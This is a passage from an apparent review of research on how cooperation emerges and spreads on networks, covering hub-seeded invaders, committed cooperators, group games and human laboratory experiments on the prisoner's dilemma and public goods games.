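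The third arrangement is a metric cluster, a group of nodes that lie next to each other on a hidden map of the network. Networks in which an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other behave as if each node had a position on such a map, with nearby nodes more likely to share a link. A metric cluster contains both hubs and low-degree nodes, but has relatively few links to the outside.

Kleineberg's main test used T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, a donation game in which the benefit is three times the cost. The networks had 20,000 agents with an average of six links each.

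| Initial cooperators | Outcome |
|---|---|
| At random | cooperation always ends very low |
| On hubs | high cooperation if degrees are very unequal; otherwise defection prevails |
| In a metric cluster | lasting cooperation if the cluster is large, triangles of linked agents are common and degrees are not too unequal |

Cooperation thus survived a harsher game than the weak one, but only when the cooperators were favourably arranged. Kleineberg's rough conditions for a metric cluster to last are more than 1,000 members, a degree exponent above 2.5 and a clustering coefficient above 0.5. The clustering coefficient is the share of an agent's pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other, averaged over agents. Cooperators did worse in several small clusters than in one large one, and each cluster's absolute size determined whether it survived. A large cluster has fewer border links relative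 to its size, so a smaller share of its members meet defectors.

Hubs weaken this protection. A large hub has links all over the map, so on networks with very unequal degrees, a metric cluster has many links to defectors outside it and collapses. When Kleineberg placed the cooperators in a connected group chosen without regard to the map, they fared as badly as when scattered.

Two real networks showed the same contrast. On a map of the internet's IPv6 connections, with exponent 2.1, cooperation stayed above 30% in some games only when the initial cooperators were on hubs. On a network of 1,905 scientific co-authors, with exponent 3.9 and many more triangles, it did so in some games only when they formed a metric cluster. Whether cooperators do better starting on hubs or in a large ordinary neighbourhood therefore depends on the network. Half the population cooperated at the start, so these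 results cannot show how small either group could be.

### From the first hubs to the rest

Cooperating hubs that survive the first rounds still have to convert the hubs that defect. In *The different cooperative behaviors on a kind of scale-free networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2013) studied networks whose agents had identical numbers of links and confirmed that links between hubs are crucial for this conversion. In *Prisoner's Dilemma Game on Clustered Scale-Free Networks under Different Initial Distributions*, Lei, Jia and colleagues found that more triangles help cooperation when only the most connected agents cooperate at the start.

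A cooperating hub can copy a defecting hub it is linked to, and Nath and colleagues conclude that many cooperating hubs are not enough to maintain cooperation.

Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations*, start with one cooperator in a random position and use weak selection. They divide a successful invasion into three stages: a cooperating hub converts its low-degree neighbours, cooperation spreads to other hubs, and it then spreads around those hubs. The second stage is the most dangerous for cooperation because the cooperating hub also gives benefits to the defecting hub. If the defecting hub earns more as a result, the cooperating hub may copy it, and the cluster of cooperators around the first hub then collapses.

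In their model, each cooperator can choose whom to help instead of helping all its neighbours. Helping a single neighbour usually made cooperation easier to establish than helping all of them. Three rules for choosing that neighbour performed differently on a 20-agent Barabási-Albert network:

- If everyone helps its best-connected neighbour, a cooperating hub quickly becomes rich and attracts followers, but it also supports defecting hubs.
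- If everyone helps its least-connected neighbour, defecting hubs receive little, but cooperating hubs are too poor to attract followers.
- If agents with few links help their best-connected neighbour and hubs help their least-connected one, cooperating hubs prosper without subsidising their rivals. This rule gave a single cooperator the best chance of taking over.

Meng and colleagues put the boundary between the two groups at a degree of N/(4ξ), where ξ is the average squared degree divided by the square of the average degree. On networks with fairly equal degrees, no agent is above the boundary, so everyone should help its best-connected neighbour. Hub invaders thus benefit from choosing partners, much as Tit for Tat players do in a mixed population, but they can choose by degree without remembering anyone's behaviour.

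### Seeding hubs in group games

Many dilemmas involve more than two people. Researchers model these with hypergraphs, in which a single link can join three or more agents that play one game together.

Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*, worked out when a cooperating hub earns more than its defecting neighbours in a public goods game. Let m be the size of each group, q_h the share of cooperators among the hub's neighbours, q_d the share among the neighbours of its defecting neighbours, and ξ the neighbours' average number of groups divided by the hub's. The hub is ahead if the part of each unit contributed that returns to the contributor exceeds

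1 / (1 + (m − 1)(q_h − ξq_d)).

At a return of 1, contributors get back what they put in, so there is no dilemma. A lower threshold therefore means that the hub can withstand a stronger dilemma.

Suppose the hub belongs to ten times as many groups as its neighbours, so that ξ = 0.1, and the cooperators are scattered at random in a large population.

| Initial share of cooperators | Threshold in pairs | Threshold in groups of three |
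|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Larger groups help the hub because each of its memberships brings contributions from more people, but at a share of 1% this advantage nearly disappears for both group sizes. A hub among scattered cooperators does almost as badly as any other node and benefits from its position only when the invaders are concentrated around it.

Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) tested the placement of a small minority of cooperators in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*. Their 2,400 agents each belonged, on average, to six pairs and two groups of three, in a network with a degree exponent of 2.1. The initial 120 cooperators, 5% of the population, occupied either the best-connected or the least-connected nodes. In pairs, a second contribution produced half as much as the first. In groups of three, each further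 contribution produced 1.5 times as much as the one before.

In a well-mixed population with these settings, the formulas of Llabrés and colleagues give two thresholds for r, the benefit of the first contribution divided by its cost. Rare cooperators start to increase in number above r = 2.18 and take over completely above r = 2.67. Compared with the well-mixed population, the transition to full cooperation came at a distinctly lower r when the 120 cooperators were placed on hubs, and at a higher r when they were placed on the least-connected nodes.

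Cooperators seeded at hubs reached a high level of cooperation at a lower r when agents who played in many pairs also played in many groups of three. When agents who played in many pairs played in few groups of three, the r needed was higher and nearly constant, but still lower than on a network where everyone had the same number of games.

These games are milder than the prisoner's dilemma, because once r exceeds 2, an agent that contributes in a pair gets back more than it put in even if its partner contributes nothing. The results therefore show that position matters across a range of group games, but they are weaker evidence about a minority that loses in every interaction with a resident.

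In *Global Network Cooperation Catalysed by a Small Prosocial Migrant Clique* (2016), Miller and Knowles simulated a group of cooperators migrating from a cooperative network into a network of defectors playing a public goods game. They found that under certain conditions a tiny number of migrants acting together can change behaviour across the whole population.

### Three hubs when the game itself evolves

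The smallest successful seed comes from a model in which payoffs can also change. In *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments*, Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2023) gave each of 2,500 agents its own payoff table. Each agent played every neighbour twice, once with its own table and once with the neighbour's. When an agent compared itself with a better-earning neighbour, it could copy the neighbour's strategy and, with a separate probability, the neighbour's payoff table.

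In a well-mixed population, cooperators had to start as about half of the population to become a majority. On scale-free networks with an average of four links per agent, Sadekar and colleagues made between 0.1% and 0.5% of the agents cooperators and placed them on the largest hubs. When agents considered copying payoff tables a tenth as often as strategies, three cooperating hubs led to about 2,000 cooperators, or 80% of the population. This held for every degree exponent they tried.

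If agents considered tables as often as strategies, success depended on the network, and cooperation fell as degrees became more equal. The three best-connected agents had about 150 links each at exponent 2.5 but about 20 at exponent 3.5, so the same number of invaders were linked to far fewer agents.

There were only three invaders among 2,500, but the residents were not all in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff tables came in equal parts from four games, including the harmony game, in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. With fixed tables in a well-mixed population, about half of the agents ended up cooperating from any starting share. Some of the 2,000 cooperators would therefore probably have appeared without the hubs' influence, and the hubs' effect was to stop the population from settling on the tables that reward defection. The placement runs seeded only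 hubs, so they do not show how many low-degree invaders would have had the same effect.

### One hub among defectors that watch reputations

A single invader can be enough when the residents defect only conditionally. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed one learning agent among nine programmed defectors. The defectors cooperated only with partners whose reputation exceeded 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Everyone started at 0, and each observed act of cooperation or defection moved a reputation up or down by 0.25, so a population of only these defectors never started to cooperate.

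The ten agents met in random pairs, and a scale-free network determined only who exchanged opinions about whom. The learning agent found by trial and error that cooperating benefited it, because three cooperative acts towards the same partner are enough to raise its reputation above the partner's threshold. The partner then cooperated, and the learning agent rated it higher in turn.

When the learning agent occupied the hub, its neighbours quickly passed on its good reputation, and its favourable ratings of others also spread. The defectors then began to cooperate with one another as well as with the newcomer. The hub helped by spreading information and did not need higher earnings, so the argument about summed payoffs does not apply here. The invader also did not need a cooperating neighbour, because the residents were already disposed to reciprocate once someone else cooperated first. If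 the residents had defected whatever their partners did, the same agent would have cooperated at a loss in every round.

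## Cooperators who never switch

Many of the seeded invasions failed because the first cooperators switched to defecting. A cooperator alone on a hub earned nothing while its defecting neighbours earned more, so it copied them. A committed agent, which some papers call a zealot, keeps cooperating whatever it earns, but other agents can still copy it.

Committed cooperators cannot die out, so their survival does not show that cooperation has spread. Eventual takeover is also a poor measure of success. If agents sometimes copy a lower earner, a finite population with committed cooperators always ends in full cooperation, the only state it cannot leave, but this may take longer than any simulation runs. Researchers therefore measure how many ordinary agents, those able to switch, cooperate once the numbers have settled.

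### The share needed when everyone meets everyone

Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, worked this out for a large well-mixed population. Ordinary agents have a total density of 1, and committed cooperators are added at density y, so they make up y/(1 + y) of the whole population, or 4.8% when y = 0.05.

The agents play the weak game, where T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. An agent's fitness is 1 − w + w × its average payoff, where w is the strength of selection, written s in the one-third rule. At each step, a randomly chosen ordinary agent copies the strategy of another agent, chosen with probability proportional to fitness.

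Let x be the share of ordinary agents that cooperate. Cooperation gains when one of the 1 − x defectors copies one of the x + y cooperators. It loses when one of the x ordinary cooperators copies one of the 1 − x defectors. Both rates contain the factor 1 − x, so cooperation grows when

(x + y) × (cooperator's fitness) > x × (defector's fitness).

The committed agents add y to the left side only, because others can copy them but they copy nobody.

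The last stage decides the outcome. Masuda shows that if cooperation still grows when x is close to 1, it also grows from every lower share. At that stage a cooperator earns 1 and has a fitness of 1, while a defector earns T and has a fitness of 1 + w(T − 1). The condition becomes 1 + y > 1 + w(T − 1), which puts the limit at

T = 1 + y/w.

Up to this value of T, all ordinary agents end up cooperating, even if they all defected at the start. Above it, only some of them do.

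Suppose T = 1.5 and y = 0.05. With w = 0.1, the limit is 1 + 0.05/0.1 = 1.5, so there are just enough committed agents. With w = 1, the limit is only 1.05 and the growth condition reduces to x < y/(T − 1), so cooperation settles at 10% of ordinary agents.

| Selection strength w | Ordinary agents who cooperate when 4.8% of everyone is committed | Committed share of everyone needed for full cooperation |
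|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 4.8% |
| 1/3 | 49% | 14% |
| 1 | 10% | 33% |

These figures are for T = 1.5. The donation game is somewhat harder, because cooperators also lose payoff when they help defectors. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1, a cooperator near full cooperation has a fitness of 1.1 and a defector 1.2. There must then be at least 0.1/1.1 committed cooperators per ordinary player, which is 8.3% of the whole population.

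Masuda also tested committed agents who sometimes copied others, as ordinary agents do, when their turn to update came. Copying a tenth of the time made little difference, but the number of committed agents mattered a great deal. The result therefore depends mainly on y and how closely people follow payoffs. Masuda considered w = 0.1 realistic for people, citing an experiment in which subjects failed to copy the best earner about 30% of the time.

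### Followers per committed agent

In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator always earns less than a defector. An ordinary defector that switches to cooperation by copying a committed cooperator is therefore copying an agent with a lower payoff. How often this happens depends on the copying rule.

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, used the Fermi rule, in which a parameter β sets how sharply the chance of copying falls as the other agent's payoff drops. Their prisoner's dilemma has T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, so a cooperator earns 0.5 less than a defector against any partner. When a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs, a switch to cooperation is less likely than a switch to defection by a factor of e^(−0.5β). Gains and losses balance when (x + y)e^(−0.5β) = x, which gives

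x = y/(e^(0.5β) − 1).

| β | Ordinary followers per committed cooperator | Committed share of everyone needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.5 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.007 | 99% |

The first row nearly matches Masuda's example, where selection was similarly weak and the defectors' advantage was also 0.5. In Cardillo and Masuda's simulations of 10,000 well-mixed agents at β = 10, committed cooperators had almost no effect on the others.

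The formula also shows why this game has no critical mass in a well-mixed population under the Fermi rule. Each committed agent brings the same number of followers until no ordinary agents are left, so cooperation never jumps. In the stag hunt, where the best move is to do whatever the partner does, every new cooperator makes cooperating more attractive to the rest. Cardillo and Masuda saw cooperation in that game jump from almost no one to everyone when about 15% were committed. Convention games, in which agents also gain by matching, have tipping points for the same reason.

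### A thousand agents on three kinds of network

Cooperators on a network can earn more than the defectors next to them, so ordinary agents may have a good reason to start cooperating. Cardillo and Masuda compared three networks of 1,000 agents with six links on average: one where every agent had exactly six, one with randomly placed links, and a Barabási-Albert network. They made randomly chosen agents committed cooperators, started everyone else as defectors, and averaged 50 runs with β = 10.

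They also tested the hawk-dove game, in which T > R > S > P. Cooperating with a defector therefore gives a higher payoff than defecting against it, and the best move is the opposite of the partner's. With summed payoffs on the Barabási-Albert network, a tiny share of committed cooperators was enough to produce almost complete cooperation.

The prisoner's dilemma needed far more committed agents. Cooperation rose clearly on the Barabási-Albert network only when more than 25% of all agents were committed, and it hardly rose on the other two networks. The payoffs may explain this high threshold. A cooperator gains 1 from each cooperating neighbour and loses 0.5 to each defecting one, so it earns a positive total only if more than a third of its neighbours cooperate. When a quarter of the agents are committed, a typical hub falls just short of that share, and a few more cooperating neighbours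 are enough to make its total positive.

The type of network made little difference when payoffs were averaged, which removes the hubs' advantage. Random and Barabási-Albert networks did slightly better than a well-mixed population in much of the prisoner's dilemma when at least a quarter of the agents were committed.

The 25% figure does not show how many committed agents a planner would need, because placing more of them at random also makes it more likely that some are well connected. At a committed share of 25%, the ten best-connected agents include at least one committed cooperator 94% of the time, compared with 40% at a share of 5%. Cardillo and Masuda suggest, based on a study of opinions, that choosing well-placed nodes could lower the threshold.

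### How committed cooperators feed defectors

Defection usually undermines itself because exploited neighbours stop cooperating, which reduces the defector's payoff. Committed cooperators never stop, so a defector next to them can exploit them indefinitely.

Committed cooperators can reduce cooperation among ordinary agents even in a well-mixed population if the game is hawk-dove. With T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating only when more than half of the population cooperates. Strong selection therefore keeps the overall share of cooperators near 50%. If 20% of the population is committed, ordinary agents supply only the remaining 30 points, so 37.5% of them cooperate instead of 50%. If half of the population is committed, almost no ordinary agent cooperates. Cardillo and Masuda found this decline in their simulations. On the Barabási-Albert network, defection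 returned at high values of T and S when too many agents were committed.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*, found a related trade-off in a multiplayer stag hunt. Committed cooperators made it easier for cooperation to start but lowered the level at which it settled.

Committed cooperators do no such harm in the well-mixed prisoner's dilemma above, because they raise the payoffs of cooperators and defectors equally, leaving the payoff gap at 0.5. The harm appears on grids, where ordinary cooperators survive only by having more cooperating neighbours than the defectors beside them.

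Si, He and colleagues (2024) simulated 100,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours, in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*. Some agents were bots, of which nine in ten always cooperated and the rest always defected. Against any partner, defecting earned an agent r more than cooperating, and mutual cooperation earned each agent 1. Without bots, clusters of cooperators survived when r was below about 0.13. When agents followed payoffs closely, adding bots reduced cooperation in this range. Above 0.13, bots raised cooperation slightly, but even when they made up half the population, fewer than 10% of ordinary agents cooperated.

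Committed cooperators scattered among defectors raise the payoffs of defectors at a cluster's border more than those of the cooperators facing them. With r = 0.1, a cooperator on a straight border has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, and earns 4.7. The defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3.3. If committed cooperators hold half of the places on the defectors' side, the cooperator earns 6.35 on average and the defector 6.05. The cooperator's lead shrinks from 1.4 to 0.3, and an uneven scattering of committed cooperators can easily reverse it.

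The bots also helped on the grid when copying depended only loosely on payoffs. *How Committed Individuals Shape Social Dynamics* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of this research, describes a similar pattern in spatial public goods games, where a moderate number of committed cooperators lowered cooperation and only a large number raised it.

Si and colleagues found one kind of bot that helped even under strict copying. In their model, each agent cooperated with some probability and copied its neighbours' probabilities instead of their moves. The bots cooperated 90% of the time. Occasionally a bot defected and earned more than the defectors around it, and a neighbour then copied its 90% probability. Ordinary agents ended up either defecting almost always or cooperating about as often as the bots.

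### A few committed leaves help and many hurt

The two joined stars from the half-cooperative simulations show both effects. Each hub has ten leaves, b = 1.5, and agents sum their payoffs and never copy a lower earner. One hub and all its leaves cooperate. The other hub defects, and so do its leaves, except for some that are committed cooperators.

| Committed leaves | Defecting hub earns (cooperating hub earns 10) | Chance per round that it copies the cooperating hub | If it does, do its defecting leaves follow? |
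|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 4.7% | no, it earns 1 and they earn 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.0% | yes, it earns 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.6% | yes, it earns 6 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 0 | the cooperating hub may copy the defecting one instead |

Committed leaves delay the hub's conversion to cooperation because the hub earns more by defecting against them. Once the hub does convert, the payoff it earns from them leads its other leaves to cooperate too. Compared with having none, two committed leaves help cooperation spread, but six hinder it.

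### Committed cooperators on hubs

On a star of defectors with ten leaves, three committed cooperators can convert the rest if they are the hub and two leaves, but ten committed leaves cannot convert the hub. The hub earns 15 by defecting against ten cooperating leaves, so it has no reason to copy them. A committed hub with no cooperating leaf also fails, because it earns nothing while its leaves earn 1.5 each. If two leaves are committed as well, the hub earns 2, which is more than the other eight leaves earn, so they start to copy it and never switch back.

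In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the hub needs more committed leaves, five in total. It loses 10 in every round, and its net payoff must exceed the 3 that each defecting leaf gets. With averaged payoffs in the weak game, the hub can never earn more than 1 per link, so the defecting leaves never copy it, however many of the others are committed.

It is hard to find a study that compares a few committed cooperators on hubs with many on low-degree nodes, in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma on a large network. The closest studies change an important part of this setup. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reports that cooperating bots have stronger effects in central positions on networks with very unequal degrees, but the bots in the simulations it cites also punished defectors, which takes away some of the profit defectors would otherwise make from committed cooperators.

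*Facilitators on networks reveal the optimal interplay between information exchange and reciprocity* (2014) studied a different kind of fixed agent on Barabási-Albert networks. A facilitator raises the payoff of cooperators but gives defectors nothing, and no other agent can copy it. Facilitators on hubs blocked the usual way hubs support cooperation. A committed cooperator on a hub avoids this problem because its neighbours can copy it, but it also raises the payoffs of neighbours that defect.

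*Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) studied a coordination game with committed agents on the eight most central nodes of a village network from rural Malawi. Its example simulations of a public goods game on the same network suggest that a committed minority can also help there by persuading others. Agents weighed their own cost of contributing against the opinions others shared with them. The committed agents always expressed full support, which could sway their neighbours even if the neighbours did not see them earning more. *NetworkGames* (2025) gave language-model agents at network hubs fixed personalities but let them choose their own moves.

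Cooperators may not need to be permanently committed for cooperation to spread. In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, agents with more links reconsidered their strategy less often. On two joined stars, a hub that became a cooperator kept cooperating long enough for its leaves to follow, which raised its payoff and made it less likely to copy the other hub. Making hubs reconsider more often than other agents usually hindered cooperation, because a hub could copy a single defecting leaf before a cluster of cooperators had formed around it.

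## People playing on networks in the laboratory

Hubs helped cooperators in the simulations mostly because agents copied neighbours that earned more, but people may not choose that way. The largest test took place in December 2011, when more than a thousand school students in Aragón, Spain, played a prisoner's dilemma at the same time on two virtual networks.

### The same cooperation on a grid and on a network with hubs

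In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) placed 625 students on a 25-by-25 grid, where everyone had four neighbours. Another 604 played on a network whose degrees ranged from 2 to 16, with a degree distribution exponent of 2.7. The students were 17 or 18 years old and came from 42 schools. Their positions were random, so classmates were rarely neighbours.

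In each round, a student picked one of two colours, and that choice applied to every neighbour. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and a player facing a defector earned nothing. This is the weak game with b = 10/7, or about 1.43. At that value, simulated agents on scale-free networks who summed their payoffs ended up cooperating almost everywhere. The students played for money and took home between 2.49 and 40.48 euros.

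The students first played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours. As a control, they then played 59 rounds in which the software gave them new neighbours each round but kept each student's number of neighbours the same. If a student took longer than 20 seconds, the computer chose, usually repeating the student's last move. It made about a tenth of all moves.

Cooperation followed nearly the same path on both networks. It started at around 60%, dropped quickly to 40% and then drifted down to about 30%. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, who reran the protocol with language models, give the averages for the original students:

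| | Grid | Network with degrees 2 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 40.5% |
| New neighbours every round | 29.2% | 32.2% |

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute the small gap between the networks to a small difference in the first rounds. Cooperation also did not change significantly with the number of neighbours a student had, although the network with hubs had so few that their behaviour is hard to estimate.

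The gap between the rows is harder to interpret because the control always came second, when the students had already learned to expect defection. The lower figures may therefore reflect experience as much as the loss of fixed partners. The order of the phases does not affect the comparison between networks, because it was the same for both groups.

### What the students responded to

The students' next move depended on their own last move and on how many of their neighbours had cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted straight lines to these responses, which give the following chances of cooperating in the next round:

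| Student's last move | Grid, no neighbour cooperated | Grid, all cooperated | Other network, no neighbour cooperated | Other network, all cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 46% | 58% | 48% | 60% |
| Defected | 35% | 20% | 31% | 28% |

This is the moody conditional cooperation that Vilone and colleagues simulated, except that students who had just defected were, if anything, less willing to cooperate when more of their neighbours cooperated. Perhaps they saw more to gain from exploiting cooperative neighbours. The payoffs that students saw in their neighbourhood did not predict their next move.

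Part of the effect of a student's last move probably comes from differences between students. Some cooperated in more than 70% of rounds and a sizeable group cooperated in fewer than 20%, so a student who has just cooperated is more likely to be a habitual cooperator.

The fitted lines are enough to predict the overall level of cooperation without any network. Suppose that a share c of the population cooperates and everyone sees that share among their neighbours. On the grid, the share in the next round is

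c(0.457 + 0.122c) + (1 − c)(0.350 − 0.149c).

Cooperation stays constant when c is 37%. The same calculation for the other network gives 39%. Both are close to the observed averages, although the formula doesn't include links or payoffs. The formula also implies that if everyone defected in one round, about a third would cooperate in the next. Cooperation among these students therefore did not need invaders to start, and a small group of invaders could not have raised its level for long.

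Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had set out to test a prediction of this kind. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), simulated populations of habitual cooperators, habitual defectors and moody conditional cooperators cooperated as much on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. That model did not include the slow decline in cooperation seen in the experiment. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suspect that some conditional cooperators gave up and became defectors. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) later explained the same data as a balance between self-interest and following the norm.

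Smaller experiments have produced similar results. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed 400 players on small grids. Players kept the same positions in 15 groups and changed positions in 10. The researchers concluded that the way people updated their strategies did not promote cooperation.

### Why the hub advantage disappears

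In the simulations, the leaves of a star usually ended up with their hub's strategy. If the leaves instead follow responses fitted to the students' choices, about 41% of them cooperate in the long run when the hub always cooperates and about 37% when it always defects, a difference of only one leaf in 23.

As a result, a cooperating hub can no longer grow rich by getting its neighbours to cooperate, and a defecting hub does not ruin itself by turning its neighbours into defectors. Even a very rich hub would have no special influence, because a neighbour with three links counts it as one of three.

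The experiment did not test the strongest form of the hub mechanism, however, because the students never saw a neighbour's total earnings. The software concealed how many links each neighbour had by dividing the neighbour's payoff by that number and multiplying it by the viewer's own number of links. A neighbour who had earned 10 units from two links therefore appeared to a student with five links to have earned 25. Simulated hubs lose most of their advantage when payoffs are averaged over links, so even students who always copied the best earner might not have followed the hubs. The evidence against copying is still fairly strong, because the students ignored the differences they did see, but an experiment that displayed raw totals might find more imitation of hubs.

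In simulations by Vilone and colleagues, cooperation among moody agents still spread mainly from hubs to less-connected agents. But these agents copied their response rules from the best-earning neighbour, while the students' moves showed no sign of following earnings.

### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

Two years later, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) found conditions under which a fixed network does help people cooperate. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, they tested the rule b/c > k, which theorists had derived for simple agents under weak selection. They arranged people in rings, with each person linked to the nearest one, two or three players on either side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60.

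In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when the software reshuffled them every round. In the second, 1,163 people recruited online played 15-round games with about 24 players each, covering all nine combinations of two, four or six neighbours with b/c of 2, 4 or 6.

Cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game in the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, and kept falling in the other six. In those three combinations, cooperators clustered, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Reshuffling the neighbours in those combinations made cooperation decline again, so the high benefit alone was not enough to sustain it.

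One possible reason is that people look for a satisfactory payoff instead of calculating the best one. With two neighbours and b = 60, a cooperator pays 20 and receives 60 from a single cooperating neighbour, for a profit of 40. With six neighbours and the same b, it pays 60 and breaks even. In general, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour makes a profit exactly when b/c > k. A person who keeps cooperating as long as it doesn't lose money would therefore follow the rule without imitating anyone.

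Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments found no network effect because their benefits were too low, but the experiment with students in Aragón met the condition that b/c exceed the average number of neighbours. For games whose payoffs do not separate into a benefit and a cost, the equivalent of b/c is (T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S). With payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0, this is 17/3, or 5.67, which exceeds both the grid's four neighbours and the other network's average of 3.13. They reply that the experiment had only one run per network and that teenagers may experiment more than adults. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why cooperation fell to about 30%. The displayed information and the instructions also differed, and a direct test would have to vary them one at a time.

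Since everyone on a ring has the same degree, the experiment cannot show whether hubs help cooperation. Defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation about one time in six, whether or not b/c exceeded k. But among cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated, only 5.1% switched to defection in each round when b/c exceeded k, compared with 14.1% otherwise. Lone cooperators thus often appear among people, and the network's payoffs mainly affect whether groups of them last.

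### Planting cooperators among people

In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) secretly replaced some players with programs to find out how far one person's cooperation spreads. Each game had 24 players, all with five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, everyone received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Every point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and gave 0.4 to each neighbour, so the contributor lost 0.6.

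Suri and Watts found that when all the players were people, contributions were similar on five different networks, ranging from four separate groups of six to random links. In later games, four of the 24 players were programs that contributed all 10 points in every round. Suri and Watts tried two ways of placing these programs on the network.

| Placement of the four programs | Effect on people |
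|---|---|
| Spread out, so that almost every person had exactly one as a neighbour | contributions rose on all five networks |
| Two adjacent pairs | people next to two programs gave more than people with none, but less than people next to one; people two steps away gave slightly less than in games without programs |

Programs that never contributed lowered contributions in the same way, so people did cooperate conditionally. Yet a second generous neighbour seems to have tempted people to take advantage of the generosity. The programs' effects did not spread beyond their direct neighbours, which contradicted a claim by Fowler and Christakis that cooperation spreads across three steps. Fowler and Christakis had used data from groups that changed every round, and Suri and Watts point out that distance in such data partly measures how a person's past affects their own present.

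Spreading the programs out therefore worked best, the opposite of what worked in simulations. Programs that always contribute don't need cooperating neighbours to keep them going, as simulated hub invaders do, so placing them together only wastes their influence on the same people. When the programs were spread out, each extra point they contributed brought between 0.8 and 1.38 extra points from the 20 people, depending on the network.

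If influence stops after one step, a planted cooperator's effect should be roughly proportional to its degree (its number of neighbours). One cooperator with 20 neighbours would then do about as much as four with five neighbours each, if those four shared no neighbours. Nobody tested this, since all the players had the same degree. The hub might do less, because its effect on each neighbour could depend on how many others that neighbour watches. Even a proportional effect would be much weaker than the one in the simulated invasions where doubling the invaders' degree multiplied their chance of success by about sixteen.

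The players saw their neighbours' contributions but not their earnings, so they could not have copied the most successful neighbour. Ten rounds also left little time for influence to spread.

### People who keep cooperating

Some people act like committed cooperators without being planted by experimenters. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 games each over 20 weekdays. In each game, two strangers, matched at random rather than through a network, played ten rounds with payoffs T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1.

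More than 80% of players cooperated in the first round on the first day. Players then learned to defect near the end of each game, and to do so earlier and earlier, because a player who expects defection in round 10 gains by defecting in round 9. This unravelling stopped after about seven days, although many theorists had expected it to continue until nobody cooperated. In at least 80% of their games after the first week, 36 of the 94 players kept cooperating until their partner defected. These 36 earned less than the others on every day but the first. According to Decision Science News, the players together still earned 84% of what full cooperation would have paid.

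The payoffs may explain how 36 people could keep the other 58 from defecting earlier. Against a resilient cooperator, a player earns 9 × 5 + 7 = 52 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, but only 7 + 9 × 3 = 34 by defecting from the start. Against someone who always defects, a player who cooperates in the first round and then defects earns 28 instead of 30. If a share q of the population are resilient cooperators and everyone else always defects, planning to wait until the last round therefore earns more on average when 18q > 2(1 − q), or q > 10%.

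More generally, if the others start defecting in round t and q exceeds 1/(11 − t), a player earns more by waiting until round 10 to defect than by joining them.

| Others start defecting in | Resilient cooperators needed to make waiting pay |
|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10% |
| Round 7 | 25% |
| Round 8 | 33% |
| Round 9 | 50% |

With almost 40% resilient cooperators, waiting becomes worthwhile once the others start defecting in round 8 or earlier. This fits what Mao and colleagues saw, since most of the other players ended up defecting from some point between rounds 7 and 10.

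Unlike the committed agents in the simulations, these cooperators retaliate once a partner defects, a strategy close to Tit for Tat. The 10% in the table is a critical mass like those for reciprocators in a well-mixed population. The experiment did not test that figure, because most people cooperated from the start. The experiment shows that a large minority can stop cooperation from collapsing, which is easier than making it spread among defectors.

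### When matching others pays

Minorities have done much better in experiments where people earn money by agreeing. Michael Kearns and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral Experiments on Biased Voting in Networks*, had 36 people choose between two colours while seeing only their neighbours' current choices. Nobody earned anything unless all 36 chose the same colour within a minute. Some people earned more if the group agreed on the first colour, and the rest earned more if it agreed on the second.

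In 27 of the 81 games, a minority preferred one colour and held the best-connected positions on a network grown by preferential attachment. The group agreed in 24 of those games, always on the minority's colour.

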